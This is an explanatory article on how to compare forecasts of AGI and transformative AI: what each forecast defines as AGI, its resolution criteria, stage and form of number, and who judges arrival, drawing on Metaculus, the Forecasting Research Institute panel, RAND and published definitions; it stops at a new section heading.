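# Comparing forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

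## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Forecasts of its arrival come from researchers, company heads, forecasting websites and mathematical models, and they range from 2027 to the second half of the century. In June 2026, the median date among users of the forecasting website Metaculus for the first "weakly general AI" system was 23 June 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from spring 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI among the experts on its panel.

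These two figures are 22 years apart but do not contradict each other, because they concern different events. Metaculus users estimated when a single system would pass a short list of set tests (2028), while the experts estimated when a product on the market would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work (2050).

### The record of a forecast

Seven entries pin down what a forecast amounts to. Here they are, filled in for the two figures above.

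| Entry | What to write down | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What will have happened, in the forecast's own definition | One "weakly general" system passes a list of tests | AI outperforms strong professionals across non-physical work, at limited cost |
| Resolution criteria | The evidence that settles the question, and the judge | Written criteria on the question page | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
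| Stage | Whether the system exists, is on sale or in use, or has changed the economy | Exists, and its makers have announced it | On sale |
| Conditions | Anything else that has to be true | None | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Form of the number | Probability by a date, median year, range, or a bare year | Median date, with quartiles | Median year, with quartiles |
| Elicitation date | When the forecasters answered | Continuous; read on 20 June 2026 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
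| Who answered | The group, and its size if known | About 1,700 users of the site | AI experts on a standing panel |

The first two entries, the event and the resolution criteria, are easy to confuse. An event is a change in the world, while resolution criteria are the written rules by which somebody will later declare that it has happened. The date of the event can differ from the date on which the criteria are met. If a system meeting the panel's definition goes on sale in 2045 but most panelists need three years to be persuaded, the correct answer to the panel's question is 2048.

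The stage a forecast refers to matters because a technology can exist for a long time before it changes much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is widely used in products; and it measurably affects the economy or national security. AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its economic effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. There is no standard correction for the gap between stages, because its length varies. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

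A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash, rather than just whether the Democrats will win. The panel's 2050 is also conditional. The experts first estimated how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median answer was 80%). They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. Because the median year excludes the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement by 2100, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is less than one half, and the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

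When a forecast was made can matter as much as how it defines AGI. The median on the Metaculus question about weakly general AI was April 2027 in August 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 in late October 2026. Comparing the June 2026 figure with another forecaster's October 2026 figure would partly measure the effect of four months of news.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, since their answers stay fixed as circumstances change. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median answers were between three and four hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation organisation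 METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

It is useful to record which group made a forecast, because groups err in different ways. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is one writer's scoring over a short period, so it would be rash to use it to correct forecasts for dates decades away.

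Some forecasts leave most of the record empty. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October, closes its nine predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to score that prediction, points out that the report gives no definition. The author and the date are known, but the event is an undefined term, the resolution criteria and the stage are blank, and the number is a year with no probability. Benaich does take scoring seriously in general, and graded his ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" cannot be compared with the panel's 2050, or with any other forecast, until somebody guesses what he meant, and the record should mark that interpretation as a guess.

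### Probability by a date, median year and spread

Of the seven entries, the form of the number needs the most explanation. A full forecast of a date spreads probability over many possible years. The usual way to report it is as a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. If T is the unknown year of arrival, the cumulative probability for a year t is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

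F never falls as t increases, because whatever has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The median year is the year in which F reaches 50%. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after that year as by it, which is a much weaker claim than expecting AGI in that year. Some forecasts have no median, because if a forecaster thinks AGI will probably never arrive, F never reaches 50%.

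The page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows such a distribution. In August 2025 the community's cumulative probability reached 25% on 9 January 2026, 50% on 19 April 2027 and 75% on 5 June 2030, with 2.3% of the probability after 2200. The dates at 25% and 75% are the quartiles, and the distance between them is a common measure of spread. The first quartile is 15 months before the median and the third is more than three years after it, so the users left much more room for a late arrival than for an early one, which the median alone would not show.

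Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, consider the same event, and both give 2040 as their median year.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| Chance by the end of 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of arrival from 2031 to 2040 | 40% | 15% |
| The same, if nothing has arrived by the end of 2030 | 40 ÷ 90 = 44% | 15 ÷ 65 = 23% |

Ana's and Ben's medians agree, but Ana gives AGI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2030, while Ben gives it better than one in three. That difference matters to a government deciding whether it needs a plan in place by then. The last row shows that if 2030 passes without AGI, Ben then gives a lower chance than Ana of AGI arriving in the following decade. He had put much of his probability on the years before 2030, and most of what remains lies after 2040.

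Forecasts with similar medians can give quite different probabilities for other dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tabulated a set of older forecasts that includes two from 2022. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast had a median of 2040 and gave a probability of 15% by 2030 and 97% by 2100. A Metaculus forecast from October had a median of 2039 and gave 29% by 2030 and 83% by 2100.

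Similar probabilities at one date can be just as misleading. Two models in the same table had probabilities of 8% and 6% by 2030, but their medians were 2052 and some time after 2100. Epoch AI cautions that the forecasts do not all define the event the same way, and it estimated some missing values by fitting a curve, so these pairs are better used to illustrate the form of a forecast than to judge who was more optimistic.

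### Where forecasts come from

Researcher surveys question many people who publish on AI. Their weakness is that those who reply may not be representative. The organisation AI Impacts sent its 2022 survey to 4,271 researchers and got answers from 738, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to respond. Expert panels question the same people repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth rounds, so a shift in that group's average comes from people changing their forecasts rather than from a change in who answered.

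Anyone can join a forecasting platform. Metaculus, according to The Decoder, combines its users' predictions into one consensus forecast and scores each user over time, which gives them a reason to return and update their predictions. On a betting market, people stake real or play money on an outcome, and readers take the price as a probability. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% in May 2026, on a loose definition of AGI that includes the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. Sarma and colleagues warn that bets on distant events tie up bettors' money for years, and that a well-funded participant can move the price in a market with little trading.

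Quantitative models derive a date from explicit assumptions. Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses the brain and evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a general system, then projects when someone could afford that much. These estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. The "semi-informative priors" model instead treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials and calculates the chance that the next one succeeds.

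Statements by individuals get the most attention and are usually the hardest to record. Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Amodei gives the early end of a range, while LeCun gives a time nearer the middle of a range that extends much later. Neither gives a probability, and it would be a mistake to compare 2026 and 2034 as if both were medians.

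AI systems have recently become a source of forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Nobody yet knows how far AI's forecasting skill carries over to less conventional questions.

### When a difference is a disagreement

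The record helps readers tell whether two forecasts disagree. Forecasts with different numbers disagree only if they cover the same event, under the same conditions, and are stated in the same form. The event is the same only if its stage and the criteria for deciding whether it has happened also match. When the forecasts were made and who made them then help explain any remaining difference.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, three groups forecast when an AI model would manage software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. These forecasts are comparable because all three groups considered the same event in the same weeks and gave the same kind of number, with no condition attached. The nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public is therefore a real disagreement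 about how fast AI will improve.

The 22-year gap between Metaculus and the panel's experts does not establish that they disagree, because the panel's event is much harder. Metaculus users may well give an earlier date than the experts for that event too, but we cannot tell from the two published medians. Comparing forecasts of the same event is also unlikely to remove every gap. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions account for much of the apparent dispute over AGI dates, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

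## Establishing what each forecast counts as AGI

Before comparing two dates for AGI, a reader has to find out what each forecaster would accept as AGI. "Human-level AI" is too loose to settle that, because a definition combines several separate demands, and tightening any one of them can move the date back by years. Six questions pull a definition apart:

- Which tasks count: cognitive work only, or physical work too?
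- Which human sets the standard: a typical adult, a typical professional, someone at the 90th percentile of a profession, or the best in the world?
- What share of the tasks does AI have to do that well?
- At what cost and speed?
- Must a single system do all of it, or can several share the work?
- Which stage does the date refer to: the AI exists, is in use, or has changed the economy?

### How each demand moves the date

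Whether a definition of AGI includes physical work affects the forecast date, because robots lag behind software. In the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) observe that most definitions cover only non-physical tasks. One exception is a set of five tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system could learn to write long, error-free programs years before it had a body good enough to pass the cooking test.

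The human standard is easy to misread because it depends on which people the system is compared with. Suppose that 5% of adults can program. A system that outperforms half of the programmers also outperforms everyone who can't program, so it outperforms 95% + 2.5% = 97.5% of all adults. But "better than a typical adult at programming" is a very low bar, since the typical adult can't program.

The share of tasks AI can do depends on whether the forecaster measures it by number or by economic value. If AI can do eight of an economy's ten kinds of task, but the other two earn half of all wages, its share is 80% by number and only 50% by economic value. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, weighted tasks by economic value in 2020 when it studied how quickly AI might go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

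Two forecasts that otherwise agree can give different dates for AGI if only one requires AI to be cheaper than people. Suppose AI can do an accountant's job to an accountant's standard, but the computing costs $400 an hour and the accountant costs $60. This AI already meets a definition with no cost limit. If its cost halves every year, it will fall to $50 in three years, so a definition that requires AI to be cheaper than people gives a date three years later. A definition can also depend on the supply of computing power. In the Open Philanthropy study, AI can "readily automate" a share of tasks only if it is good enough to do them and there is enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace.

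Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines AGI as AI that can readily do 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is one unified system or many working together. A large collection of specialised systems could therefore count as AGI under this definition, even if none of them is general. It would not count for Metaculus' question about weakly general AI, which requires a single system.

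### What the published definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires autonomy, a system that needs constant supervision wouldn't qualify, however good its work. OpenAI did not specify which humans the systems must outperform, at what cost, or whether physical work counts. Plenty of paid work is physical, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning paid work or autonomy. A forecast that uses "OpenAI's definition" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two texts it means.

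Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with levels. A system is a "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled" means having the skill that the task requires, so an AI's programming is compared with that of programmers. "Expert AGI" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional AGI" requires the 99th, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. A system can qualify by demonstration without being on the market. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%.

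"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its scale. It puts many at Competent, including that of Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI. It puts OpenAI's at Exceptional, and that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, at Emerging, the lowest level for AI. The placement of OpenAI's definition is open to question, because nothing in OpenAI's charter requires AI to match the top 1% of skilled adults.

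In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different human standard. They would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties such as reasoning and attention. They would measure speed separately and test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that, as a result, the same model seems more intelligent when it has better software around it.

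*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems against it. It adapts tests from human psychology in ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

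AGI on this definition needs all ten domains, and both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the rise in their totals can't be used to predict when that domain will start to improve. The totals rose 30 points in two years, or 15 a year. At that rate the missing 43 points would take about three more years and AGI would arrive in 2028, but this assumes that long-term memory storage will improve in time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting all ten scores with the total.

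How much the gaps matter depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four parts and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is 6.3. (A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation must use a tiny positive number instead.) GPT-5 scored 50 for culture, and its geometric mean is 87.1, only slightly below its ordinary average of 90. Two forecasters could agree on the tests and the human standard and still expect AGI in different years if only one of them lets strong domains offset weak ones.

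Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI and do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. They distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a measure of AGI because a narrow technology like the iPhone can generate billions. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

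"Transformative AI" belongs to another family of definitions, which concern AI's effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rough version and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the detailed version, AI can qualify in any of three ways:

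- it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of all wages, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people;
- it is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.

Karnofsky notes that neither version strictly implies the other. He also points out that AI could be transformative without being general, for example by speeding up science in a few important fields.

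Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative model, with a median of around 2050. The model itself would come later, since someone would still have to pay for the training and make it work. Adding even a few years for this would change how the forecast compares with others.

| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Share of tasks | Cost and speed | One system or several | Stage |
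|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Economically valuable work; physical work unclear | "Humans" | Most | No limit | "Systems" | Unclear; probably exists |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Cognitive, including learning new skills | Median adult who has the skill | Most; exact share open | No limit | One | Exists |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cognitive, in ten domains | Well-educated adult | All ten domains in full | Speed is one domain; no cost limit | One | Exists |
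| Davidson | Cognitive | Professional | 100% | "Readily" | Either | Exists |
| Karnofsky, rough version | Any | None | None | No limit | Either | Has changed society |
| Karnofsky, jobs test | Work people did for pay in 2016 | Workers in those jobs | Most jobs, or over half of wages | Costs about as much as people | Either | Exists |
| Cotra | Enough to be transformative | None | None | Training is affordable | One | Could exist, if somebody pays |

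Any reading of the vague or missing entries is a guess, as it was with "AGI 2027".

### The gap between stages

The last column of the table uses the three stages from the RAND report: existence, deployment and societal transformation. Sarma and colleagues think existence may be hard to establish, because benchmarks can demonstrate narrow skills but the broad abilities that matter most are difficult to verify in a laboratory.

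The researcher (AGI by 2030) and the economist (no major effect on labour until 2045) can both be right only if AGI exists for at least 15 years before it transforms labour. If the economist also thinks that AGI would transform the labour market within five years, she can't expect AGI before 2040, so she and the researcher disagree. It therefore helps to check what a forecaster has written about this gap before deciding that two dates are compatible.

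It would be a mistake to estimate the gap between AGI and economic transformation from history alone. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity, and adding that delay to AGI in 2030 would put the transformation between 2050 and 2070. Sarma and colleagues caution that past gaps may not hold for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But their evidence for speed is ChatGPT's rapid growth, which shows that people can start using a product quickly, not that productivity will rise quickly as a result.

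### Why transformative AI is hard to date

A date for transformative AI depends on the world as well as on the AI. Suppose that the AI of 2030, with no further progress, would remake the economy by 2045, but that the AI of 2033 does it by 2035. Forecasters who agree on all of this could reasonably date transformative AI to 2030, when the first systems capable of the transition appeared; to 2033, when the systems that brought it about appeared; or to 2035, when it showed up in economic output. On the loosest reading, which gives 2030, anyone who thinks that today's AI would eventually transform the economy has to say that transformative AI already exists.

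The length of the delay depends on regulation, energy supply, wars and how quickly firms reorganise, so the forecaster has to predict those too. A country that restricted AI heavily could postpone the transition by decades without making the systems any less capable.

The size of the change is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four existing definitions and describes them all as somewhat ambiguous. Forecasters often substitute a measurable event, such as the tenfold acceleration in economic growth that Sarma and colleagues mention. If growth is normally 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would raise it to 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of 23. This settles what to measure, but growth depends on the rest of the world as well as on what AI can do. Karnofsky's jobs test avoids most of this difficulty because it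 concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone lets it.

### Do forecasters read the definition?

Critics of this kind of analysis think definitions are a distraction, because forecasters have a general impression of when "AGI" will come and give roughly that date however the term is defined. Muehlhauser provides some evidence for this view in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He reports that most people who come across the definition take it to mean a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy intends, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". This evidence comes from the organisation's own experience rather than a survey, and it concerns readers in general rather than forecasters.

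In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers expect machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) decades before machines could carry out every occupation (FAOL). The dates would have been closer if respondents had relied on a single fixed impression of AGI. But the two events are so similar in meaning that the gap doesn't prove respondents read the definitions carefully.

If the critics are right, correcting for definitions can hide a real disagreement. Suppose one group gives 2032 for an easy definition and another gives 2040 for a hard one. A reader who thinks the hard definition would take eight years longer to meet would conclude that the groups agree. But if neither group paid attention to its definition, they disagree by eight years about when AGI in general will arrive. Their dates would also be of little use to a planner who needs to know when the event described in a definition will happen,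 because neither group forecast that event.

It is probably best to make the comparison twice, with and without the correction, and to rely only on conclusions that hold both times. Forecasters' reasons can also help show whether they read the definition. Somebody who explains why a cost limit adds three years has clearly read that limit. Somebody who gives the same year for passing a short exam and for replacing every office worker probably hasn't read the definitions, unless she expects extraordinarily fast progress. The objection is weakest against quantitative models like Davidson's, because the definition is part of the calculation.

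### Choosing a reference event

Once the definitions are clear, the person comparing them needs a reference event, a single definition to which all the forecasts can be related. It should come from the decision at hand. In planning exercises from 2024, Sarma and colleagues report, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two government offices, one responsible for AI safety and the other for employment, could sensibly choose events like these:

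| Demand | Safety measures | Labour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AI research and development | Paid work, office and manual |
| Human standard | The developer's own researchers | A typical worker in each job |
| Share of tasks | Nearly all | Half, weighted by wages |
| Cost and speed | Whatever the developer will pay | Cheaper than the worker |
| One system or several | Either | Either |
| Stage | Exists inside a company | In use by employers |

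The safety office needs an early event, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is on general sale, and one well-funded user may be enough to cause that harm. Sarma and colleagues argue for this reason that safety measures should depend on capability. They are particularly concerned about the automation of AI research, which could speed up all later progress, and they suggest reassessing plans if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. AGI could also be the wrong event for the safety office to use. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, might arrive before or after AGI, and several AI companies already tie their safety rules to specific dangerous capabilities instead of to general intelligence.

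A brilliant system that stays in a laboratory changes little for the employment office. Price matters because an employer has little reason to replace a $60 accountant with a $400 machine. Manual work also matters, though most definitions of AGI leave it out. The expert panel's forecast of 2050 is closer to what the office needs than Metaculus' forecast of 2028, because the panel's definition includes a cost limit and requires a product on sale. However, it covers only non-physical work and doesn't require that employers actually use the product.

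Forecasts of AI's effect on employment may not need a threshold for AGI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI as taking over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and calculates wages, unemployment and growth over that period. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. An office that used this approach would ask forecasters for the unemployment rate in 2030 without mentioning AGI.

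Sarma and colleagues think labour policy can wait for economic effects to appear, because these leave more time to observe and adjust. That advice depends on the gap between stages staying long, and they doubt that it will. An employment office would therefore benefit from also tracking a capability forecast as an early warning. Both offices should write down their reference event before looking at any dates, so that nobody chooses a definition because it gives a convenient year.

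## Checking who will decide that AGI has arrived, and on what evidence

A precise definition of AGI doesn't settle who will apply it. If AGI means AI that outperforms a typical professional, somebody has to choose the professionals, examine the results and announce a verdict. Forecasters who expect to be scored have good reason to predict that verdict, even if they think it will be wrong. Published forecasts leave the decision to a list of tests, a panel, a single person, a company or nobody in particular, and any of these can date the arrival of AGI years earlier or later than most people would.

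### A list of tests

Two long-running questions on Metaculus depend on tests. The easier one is now about the first "weakly general" AI system, but an early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. Metaculus renamed the question but kept its four tests, so forecasts of the same event were first labeled as forecasts of AGI and later as forecasts of something weaker. The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold, a betting site, has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which gives the criteria in full.

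| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Scores at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-answering set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
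| Mathematics or programming | Reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming set, with one answer per problem |
| Game or physical task | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |
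| People who could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. An annual contest of this kind offered the Loebner Silver Prize for a program that could fool the judges in writing. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The SAT is an American college admissions exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for programs that learn from their score, because a player can go a long time without earning any points.

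A system that averages 95% on the question-answering set but scores 70% on one of the set's tasks fails the harder question, which requires 75% on each task. The Turing test and the model car require only one successful demonstration each.

Both questions also require one "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress during a game. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, each built for one of the tests, rather than to add a test of introspection.

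Any of three things can settle the harder question, whichever comes first:

- somebody demonstrates a single system that meets all the criteria;
- its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them;
- a committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, decides by majority vote.

The early text of the easier question has the same first two routes and reserves the vote for disputes. The answer to both questions is the date when the public could first read or hear about the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later. If a company describes a system in March 2028 and the committee accepts it in October 2029, the answer is March 2028.

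A system could pass all four of the easier tests and still be useless in most office jobs, since none of the tests involves working on a project for weeks or dealing with a client. It could also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A model trained on much of the public internet was probably trained on more than nine SAT exams, and outsiders usually have no way to check. Companies have little commercial reason to run their best model for days on an old video game, so the ability could exist well before anyone demonstrates it. A statement by the developers would take the place of a demonstration, but only if someone at the company cares enough about the question to make one.

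Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thinks AI has already met three of the four easier tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are one commentator's claims, not rulings, and they name three different models, whereas the question requires one. The GPT-3 claim also looks too generous, because OpenAI's 2020 results put that model below 80% on Winogrande, though later models have done better.

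The Turing test is harder to judge. A judge can change her questions as soon as she finds a weakness, while *Montezuma's Revenge* has a fixed number of rooms. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, so a model that fools casual users in a short chat may not meet it.

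The easier question was still open for forecasts in late October 2026, and the harder one was still open in July of that year.

### A panel's vote

The expert panel's forecast of 2050 comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, and its question combines a detailed definition with a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
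- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if professionals later become more productive, perhaps with AI's help. The word "every" makes the first criterion very demanding. A system that can do 99% of the tasks in all occupations but one, and 85% in that one, would not count as AGI.

The cost limit is fairly loose. For the $60-an-hour accountant in the earlier example, it is $300 an hour. If costs halve every year, as they did there, the $400-an-hour AI meets the limit in about five months instead of three years.

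The panel's date, however, is for when a majority of panelists agree that AGI exists, not for when a system meets these criteria. Nobody is likely to test an AI in every occupation, so the panelists will have to judge from benchmarks, news and their own experience. They could be slow to accept that AGI has arrived, or accept it too soon because a system is impressive in the occupations they know best. By 2050 the panel will probably have different members, if it still exists, so a forecaster has to predict the opinions of people she may never have heard of.

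A footnote in the same announcement gives a different version of the definition, in which AGI arrives in the first year that a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version is harder to satisfy in one respect, because the system has to outperform the best human instead of reaching the 90th percentile. It is easier in two others, because it leaves out the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. The main text is probably the better guide to what the panelists had in mind, because it has the numbers a forecaster would need.

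An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of votes can be reported as a probability. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

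To see why, imagine two panelists, Carla and Dev. Carla is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will nevertheless call it rapid. Dev thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. His expected share is

0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%.

Both can answer 23%, but Carla sees no chance of a majority for the rapid scenario, while Dev sees a 23% chance. Dev could also reasonably answer 0%, because 0% is the most likely result of the vote. Nobody can work out their probabilities from the shares alone, just as nobody can work out a candidate's chance of winning an election from a forecast that she will get 55% of the vote.

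A co-author of the report defended using a future vote, arguing that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a question no measurement can settle, and that the results could be expressed as the probability that reality would best match a scenario. By early December 2025, though, the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

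The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Under that wording, Carla would answer 0% and Dev 23%. These answers would be probabilities, although they would still be about the panel's opinion of AI.

Some questions leave the decision to a panel that doesn't exist. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the date on Metaculus' easier question, but was to resolve YES only if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived. It didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree. One trader bet against it based on Metaculus' criteria, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet, arguing that industry experts are biased. The market's price of 29% therefore mixed forecasts made under different rules.

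### One person's judgment

Naming a single judge avoids the problem of counting votes. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included a forecasting question on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI. Another XPT question was based on tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

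This method has advantages. Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades, and forecasters can read his work to find out what would persuade him. Unlike a fixed list of tests, his judgment can also reflect evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question. But two forecasters who agree about the future of AI may give different dates because one thinks Bostrom is easier to convince. He might also change his standard, decline to comment, or die before AGI arrives. He was born in 1973, so a question that ran to 2100 would need a rule for replacing him.

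Betting sites often rely on the person who wrote the question to judge the outcome. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the harder Metaculus question could resolve because of a system that isn't really AGI. It will resolve NO if the market's creator feels "comfortable" calling that system AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that the tests would prove too weak. Only a handful of people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence of informed opinion. But the market does show that adding a personal judgment to a question with detailed tests can change the event being forecast.

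When the criteria are unclear, traders also start to forecast how the judge will rule. In the discussion under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, people were still debating draft criteria that might change to fit "the spirit of the question". One trader preferred to define AGI as a drop-in remote worker, meaning AI that could take over a remote employee's job. He assumed that, without clear criteria, the market would resolve YES only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people. A trader with the same view of AI who expected a more lenient ruling would have paid a higher price for YES.

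### A company's announcement or a contract

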